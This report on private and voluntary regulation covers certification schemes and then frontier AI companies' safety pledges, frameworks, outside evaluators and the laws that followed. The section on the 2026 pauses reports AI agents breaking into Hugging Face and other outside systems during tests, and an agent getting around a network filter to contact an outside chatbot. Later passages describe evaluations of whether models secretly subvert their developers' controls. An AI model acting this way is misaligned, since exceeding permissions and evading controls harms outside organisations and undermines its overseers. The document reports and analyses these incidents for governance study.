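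Scholars of **political institutions**, such as Bartley and Luc Fransen, would see the board as the result of a fight between interest groups. Fransen doubts that discussion reliably brings opponents together, since it can also deepen their distrust. These scholars would also object to the idea that the state "steps in", because it has been involved all along. Governments of timber-exporting countries blocked a proposal to introduce certification through the International Tropical Timber Organization, an intergovernmental body, which pushed campaigners towards a private scheme. Whether early action helps depends on who is in power and what they believe. According to Grabs and colleagues, these scholars were cautiously optimistic about private regulation at first and became more critical as they followed the schemes over time.

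Those who study **power in supply chains** would ask who paid for the new arrangement. Retailers demand a label, but growers and forest owners pay for the audits and often receive little or none of any higher price, even when the scheme has an independent board. Many of these scholars want stronger public regulation, and some of their historical work suggests that the state withdrew too soon. In the 1990s governments dismantled the International Coffee Agreement and many national marketing boards, which had managed supply, and schemes such as Fairtrade tried to protect producers in their place.

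**Neo-Gramscian** scholars take their name from Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who argued that a dominant group rules largely through the consent of others. They would see the board as a small concession that let the paper companies keep what mattered most to them. They also have little trust in early state action, because governments rely on business for jobs and tax revenue and often share its priorities. Grabs and colleagues quote Bloomfield's warning against restoring control to states without asking "for whom they are regulating".

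More evidence would not settle all of this, because the five approaches partly address different problems. An early public definition solves the problem of shoppers being unable to tell labels apart, but if the problem is what coffee farmers earn, it may only give them another audit to pay for. Grabs and colleagues worry that policymakers will listen mainly to scholars who already share their assumptions.

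The evidence is better on whether public intervention crowds out private schemes. *Evaluating Public Interventions in Private Governance* (2020), the last chapter of Renckens's book, finds that the EU's rules on organic food and biofuels set minimum standards for private schemes but left private bodies with most of their authority. It also finds that the rules improved sustainability somewhat, though with evident gaps. *Unbundling the Regime Complex* (2016) argues from environmental cases that private authority can help public rules solve problems more effectively.

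These findings support a public minimum, but they are weaker evidence on whether to set one early. The EU regulated organic farming about twenty years after private associations had begun to write standards, and could draw on their experience. Nobody knows how well the EU would have done without that experience. Waiting can also harm people, as it did Enron's investors.

### How crowded is the field?

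Abbott and colleagues use organisational ecology, in which a population of organisations changes mainly because new ones enter and others fail, and much less because existing ones adapt. They think private regulators are more adaptable than this implies, so they also consider the strategies that individual organisations choose.

At first, each new scheme makes this kind of organisation more familiar and acceptable, which helps the next one. Competition for resources outweighs this effect only later. Abbott and colleagues draw the result as a curve of growth that rises and then falls. A simple equation from biology has a similar shape:

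Change in number per year = r × N × (1 − N / K)

Here N is the number of schemes, K is the number the field can support, and r is the yearly growth rate when N is far below K. Suppose r is 0.4 and K is 50. A field of 5 schemes gains about 2 a year, a field of 25 gains 5, and a field of 45 gains about 2 again. A field of 60 loses about 5 a year. If demand for the label halves and K drops to 25, a field of 45 schemes goes from gaining about 2 a year to losing about 14.

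This complicates the table's column on rival schemes, where a "yes" can be good for a scheme at one time and bad at another. A second or third label may help the first by making certification seem normal, but a thirtieth may only confuse buyers.

Abbott and colleagues call private regulators a "rapid-but-fragile" kind of organisation. A few founders can set one up quickly and cheaply, but many of these organisations will fail. Intergovernmental bodies are slow to create and hard to abolish. For example, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol voted in 2001 to create a fund for adapting to climate change, and it approved its first project in 2010. By contrast, environmental groups and investors founded the Climate Bond Initiative in 2010, and it published a prototype standard for wind-energy bonds a year later.

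A fragile organisation does best when it avoids conflict. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private standard for measuring a company's emissions, appeared in 2001, when hardly anyone else offered one. By 2012, 81 per cent of the world's 500 largest companies used standards based on it, although the source may be counting only those that reported emissions. Other schemes tie themselves to public rules. About 80 per cent of private carbon offset standards recognised the rules of the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, which made the standards more likely to remain usable under later regulation.

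On this view, a government can help a private scheme early by lending it authority or money, without writing any rules. In 1997 the UN Environment Programme helped found the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for companies' environmental reports. The programme also arranged the initiative's launch at the UN General Assembly and recruited governments to host its headquarters.

Abbott and colleagues describe their evidence as a "plausibility probe". They chose climate policy because they expected their theory to work there, so the examples show that the theory can fit, but not that it usually does. They also expect private regulators to face harder conditions as their field becomes more crowded. The largest may become bureaucratic and defend their territory, becoming "dinosaurs" that newer kinds of organisation replace.

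### Limits of the evidence

**Researchers study surviving schemes more than failed ones.** Few have counted the failures, so many claims about what makes schemes last remain untested. Suppose that 100 schemes start and 25 survive, and that 20 of the survivors have the backing of a large retailer. If 60 of the 75 failed schemes had the same backing, the share is 80 per cent in both groups. Retailer backing then made no difference, though it would seem important to anyone who looked only at the survivors.

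**Forestry dominates the research.** Bernstein and Cashore built their three phases mostly on forest cases, and several later theories also rely on forestry. Wood is a physical product that auditors can trace from owner to owner, and shoppers can choose it by its label. Lessons from forestry may not apply where there is nothing comparable to trace or label. Grabs and colleagues add that the schemes of the 1990s grew up when governments were unusually willing to leave problems to markets, and that similar schemes might do worse in another period.

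**The ratings were made after the outcomes were known.** A threat of law is easy to call strong once the law has passed, so the pattern in the table probably looks neater than it was. The outcomes are debatable too. EU organic food counts as a takeover because public authorities now write the basic rules, but Renckens stresses how much authority private schemes kept, which sounds more like a hybrid. Cashore, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Private authority and public policy interactions in global context*, object more generally to treating public and private governance as separate or fixed. Their objection is fair, but comparing cases requires some kind of categories.

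**Joint causes are hard to separate.** Even if each of the seven conditions were either present or absent, there would be 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possible combinations, and twelve cases can cover at most twelve. Some conditions, such as concentration and fragmentation, also tend to occur together. *Regulation and Economic Globalization* points out that private schemes often start where public institutions have already proved inadequate. If such a scheme achieves little, its design may be poor or the problem may be unusually hard. Survey experiments can change one condition at a time, but they measure opinions, not what happens to a regime over twenty years.

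### What can be known in advance?

A fairer test would be to rate the conditions before the outcome is known. Concentration and fragmentation are the easiest to rate because this takes only market shares and a list of schemes. State expertise can also be judged fairly well from an agency's staff, its inspections and its record of correcting industry proposals.

Market leverage is harder to assess, because membership can stay high after leverage has gone, as it did with the Comics Code. Firms that leave are a better guide. Several Alaskan salmon processors left the MSC and then returned, which showed that its label still had some leverage over them. Marvel's unapproved comics sold normally, an early sign that the Code was losing its leverage.

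Bills, hearings and official deadlines are public, but observers can only forecast whether a law will pass. They can write the forecast down with a date so that they cannot adjust it later. Firms' gain from rules that bind their rivals is partly hidden, because only the firms know their own costs, but their testimony on particular bills gives some indication.

Observers can judge how badly a scandal would damage a regime, even though they can't predict when one will happen. The risk of serious damage is greatest when a private body vouches for individual firms and hardly ever fails one. Anyone could have seen this pattern in the accountants' peer reviews during the quarter of a century before Enron.

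## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept to it?

Developers of the most capable AI models have been making public safety promises since July 2023, first to the White House and most recently in Paris in November 2026. In between, many also wrote safety frameworks, which set out their own risk thresholds, tests and safeguards. Like most company pledges, these promises carry no penalty of their own for breaking them beyond embarrassment.

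| Promise | Companies | Notable absentees | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, later 16 | xAI, Mistral AI, all Chinese developers | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Mainly the company | None |
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | 12 by December 2025 | Mistral AI, Samsung | Mainly the company | None in the frameworks themselves |
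| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign developers | An outside evaluator that the company chooses | None |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 10 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI | Independent experts, on terms still to be settled | None |

### From Washington to Seoul

The first seven companies to sign in 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT). Eight more joined that September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight commitments:

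1. Test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming), with outsiders as well as staff.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance through watermarks.
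6. Publish reports on what models can do and where they fail.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded the chatbots people were already using. The September text covered models more powerful than each signatory's own best model. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody had the job of checking whether they did.

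At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess their models for potential harms and to set thresholds at which the risks become "intolerable", according to Hemmadi (2024), in *AI safety institutes form network*. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce those risks. The sixteen included Samsung, Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later.

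The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Whether a company has published one is easy to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. By that count, eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline by at least ten months. xAI published a draft in time and said a final version would follow within three months, but it took six. Later counts will be weaker evidence of voluntary compliance, since laws in California and the EU now require the largest developers to have such documents.

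The promise not to build a dangerous model is harder to check. Each company sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous, so it can keep the promise either by being careful or by setting the thresholds very high.

### A safety framework at work

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a framework can affect what a company does. Under the version then in force, the company went through these steps:

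1. **Threshold.** Anthropic asked whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. **Test.** In one of several tests, small groups of people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards. Graders gave the first group's plans 25 per cent on average and the second group's 63 per cent.
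3. **Judgement.** Anthropic divided one score by the other to get the "uplift", 63 / 25 ≈ 2.5. It had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.
4. **Safeguard.** Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied its next level of protection as a precaution. Separate AI systems now screened conversations and blocked dangerous answers. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its servers, which makes the weights slower to steal.

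The result was below both of Anthropic's limits, so a company looking for an excuse could have called the model safe. But each average had a margin of error of 13 points, so at the extremes the uplift could have been as low as about 1.3 (50 / 38) or as high as about 6.3 (76 / 12). Anthropic's caution was therefore sensible, and the framework probably made it easier to justify inside the company.

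Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the test and interpreted the result. It could also amend the rules at any time, whereas a forest certifier can't rewrite the standard the week before an audit. About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill and access to steal the weights.

OpenAI's framework had two main levels. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical for cyber attacks, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.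 The threshold changed how OpenAI handled the model but did not hold up its release for long.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their original wording. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three indicators covering security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, which made 480 decisions. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

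The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed more than a year after the first seven, came last with 13.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent. Companies that made no audio or image models got the points automatically, which raised the average. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

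Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The lower figure fits the other numbers better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and the two remaining companies can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent.

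Rewards for outsiders who report flaws also did badly, at 34 per cent. This is more surprising, because a company that wants people to use a reward scheme has no reason to keep it secret. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the American government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

What a company discloses can understate or overstate what it does. A company may guard its model weights well and say little about it, because a detailed description would help thieves. The companies had promised to publish what they did only in the sixth commitment, on public reporting. A company can also publish a good policy and neglect it. The scorers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because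 of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The percentages also depend on how many indicators each topic has, so they don't show what share of a promise a company kept. Public reporting has seven indicators and weight security has three, so reporting counts for more than twice as much in the total, regardless of its importance for safety.

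The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also did better than the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Studies of certification schemes face the same problem with early members. A test like King and Lenox's would need to compare the signatories with similar developers that had not signed.

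### Later reviews

More recent reviews have also found large differences between companies. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The grades depend partly on what the institute thinks companies ought to do, so a low grade does not prove that a company broke a promise.

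In March 2025 Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the accompanying safety document weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which called for openness about risks. Google replied that it was keeping them. Both sides could claim to be right because the commitments set no deadline for reporting after a release, whereas a certifier's rules would have set one.

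### When companies rewrite their own rules

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google wrote in its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and a footnote in Anthropic's allowed weaker safeguards in much the same situation.

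There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company may prevent little harm by withholding the same help, and may lose customers to the less careful firm. But the clauses let the least careful developer influence the standards of all the others. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and has a commercial interest in the answer.

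Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In earlier versions of its framework, it had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relied instead on published safety plans and regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them.

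Anthropic changed the rule openly, and its framework had always allowed amendments, so this was not a breach. But people who had relied on the pledge lost what made it valuable, the commitment to stop even when stopping was expensive. Anthropic could undo that commitment by publishing a new document, so it was never the binding restraint that the preemption model assumes. The Risk Reports partly replace it. Outsiders can examine them, and METR has reviewed several, but they do not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

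### The pauses of 2026

The companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

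Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. It said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

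These decisions are the best evidence that developers will make real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a product launch while its rivals kept working. Anthropic paused six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so weakening the commitment did not rule out a pause.

These pauses are weaker evidence that the written commitments bind anyone. Apart from the restrictions on Astra in early August, the companies mostly acted after something had already gone wrong, and they decided for themselves how much to stop and when to restart. A company facing lawsuits, angry customers and talk of new laws might have paused without any framework. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the *New York Times* found OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face.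 According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives pressed for faster testing, and the models did not get adequate security checks. If that account is right, OpenAI's internal rules failed when they would have been easiest to follow.

### The Joint Commitment and the Paris call

On 29 September 2026 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document with President Trump. It has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

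- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

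The first layer was a direct response to the summer's break-ins. The third was the first shared promise to have outsiders check a company's whole system of controls. The outside checks in the 2023 commitments were limited to testing models. But the four layers include neither risk thresholds nor a promise to hold back a dangerous model, which were the core of the Seoul commitments.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards. Until they do, an evaluator can assess whether a company's controls work as the company intends, but not whether the company's aims for those controls are adequate. Responsible Care's outside audits had the same weakness.

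Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, saw it as a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing these systems unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

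Six weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered governments and companies for the Paris call for AI safety and security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November, according to a Canadian government statement summarised in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). So did the heads of ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed.

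The United States and China did not, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit points out. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on the Canadian list. Global News counts Japan among the supporters, but Japan's prime minister stressed afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the duties. Developers promised to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have a way of shutting the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both agreed to develop a common evaluation framework and to collect the non-sensitive results in a standard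 format in a public repository.

That repository could make company documents easier to compare than the hundreds Wang and colleagues had to search. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency set no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

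### Have the outside evaluators moved in?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more specific promise on 12 September, that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same pledge for his company that day. Unlike ordinary outside testers, who see a finished model for a short time, embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and talk to the people who build it.

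Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and said that pooled or government funding would be better. That would bring the arrangement closer to the common fund that paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

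A month later, six METR employees started work at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. They have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover.

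METR is also financially more independent than Accenture. It takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and is funded by donations and public money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But Anthropic still chose METR, and could presumably choose another evaluator next time. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

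Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

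Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks to spot dangers early. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, which can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish what it finds.

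OpenAI took longer, and its start was troubled. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, an evaluator who depends on frank conversations would learn less there.

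On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

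Apollo's task is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

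OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because OpenAI gives evaluators "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs, which is narrower than an employee's general access. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, which calls only for an independent assessment, and they probably meet that lower standard. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says longer engagements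 will follow.

Anthropic has carried out its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI has carried out part of its pledge. Both had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters, and Anthropic gave up much of that control during the negotiations. Whether the remaining limits matter will become clearer when an evaluator wants to publish findings that would delay a release or embarrass the company.

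## How much of the AI commitments has become law?

President Biden made one of the 2023 White House commitments compulsory within months. In October 2023 he ordered developers of very large models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

The EU and several American states have since put more of the promises into statutes, which are harder to undo. Most of these laws require developers to keep their promises but let them choose what to promise.

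| Law | Promises that became duties | Who writes the content | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce severe risks, protect model weights, report incidents | EU law in outline, a code of practice in more detail, the developer for its own risk limits | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents | The developer | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
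| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | The developer | An office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Let outsiders check, every year from 2028 | Mainly the developer | An independent auditor | No audit penalties before 2028 |
| California's AB 1405, from 2029 | None for developers; auditors must register and stay independent | The state, with professional standards | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

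### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train. Article 55 requires their developers to:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole
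- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Independent experts supplied some of the detail in a code of practice in July 2025, after hearing from nearly 1,000 participants, including the AI companies. Under its safety chapter, a developer does roughly the following:

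1. It writes a safety framework that divides risks into levels and states which levels it will accept.
2. Before releasing a model, it assesses at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It has independent evaluators test the model too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.
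4. It sends the Commission a report on the model, normally by the day of release.
5. If something goes badly wrong, it reports the incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The deadline for the model report fills the gap in the Seoul commitments that the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed. But the report goes to the Commission, and the public may see only a summary.

Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, but they don't get the formal presumption of compliance that toy makers get from harmonised standards. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Article 55 still applies to Meta's largest models, so Meta has to show the Commission in some other way that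 it complies.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the EU market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. A year later, Newsom signed a less strict bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and contains no such ban.

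SB 53's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

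The duty to follow the framework makes the biggest difference. A developer that ignored its own framework used to risk only embarrassment, but now the Attorney General can sue it. The $1 million fine is small, though. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue equals about eleven days' revenue.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is also limited. It covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which OpenAI's agents did not cause when they broke into Hugging Face. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

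In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a tougher bill than California's SB 53. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53 by removing the ban and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

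Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits starting in 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes the audits as the main difference between SB 315 and the laws in California and New York. The audits check compliance, so an auditor can tell the public authorities whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, but not necessarily whether the framework is strict enough.

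AI companies disagreed about these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that it would formalise what Anthropic already did and that without it developers might cut back on safety to compete. Tchibo and Ritter Sport wanted a German supply-chain law for the same reason. OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Its president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

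### Following a framework or meeting a standard?

Suppose two companies each test a new model and find that it makes a novice three times as good at planning a biological attack. The first company's framework forbids release above a factor of 2.8, and the second's forbids it above 5. If both release their models, only the first company breaks SB 53, although the models are equally dangerous. If the state set a limit of 2.8 for every company, both would break the law.

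A law of the first kind can therefore punish the more careful company. It also gives every company a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises. The first company could raise its limit to 5 before the release, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

The wording of a framework matters much more once it has legal force. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a High cyber risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed text itself, whereas a regulator that had written the rule could have said what it meant.

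Lawmakers still have some reason to start with the companies' own frameworks, because nobody knows whether 2.8 is the right limit, or whether a ratio of test scores is even the right measure. An official who picked a number now might pick badly, as supporters of the learning approach to private standards would expect. SB 53 at least makes the companies' different limits public, so a legislature could later use the best of them. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't legally publish a strict framework and only pretend to follow it.

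The EU falls between the two approaches. Developers propose their own limits, but the Commission can reject them as inadequate. How strict the system is will depend on decisions the Commission has yet to make.

### Enforcement so far

There has been very little enforcement. As of early December 2026, no fine against a frontier developer under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to be public. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, a short time for such an investigation. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away.

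It is therefore too early to tell whether the laws have changed what developers do. A company may comply because it fears a fine, or because it was already doing what the law requires. The first contested case would provide better evidence, particularly if a developer had to defend in court how it had interpreted its own framework.

### What California asks of private verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, SB 813, had a very different purpose when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model if a private body chosen by the state's Attorney General had certified it. Because a developer could have paid for a certificate that protected it from lawsuits, it would have had a strong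 reason to look for a lenient certifier.

By June 2026 the bill had changed again. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a state commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". If those provisions had survived, a California public body would have helped define how safe a model should be.

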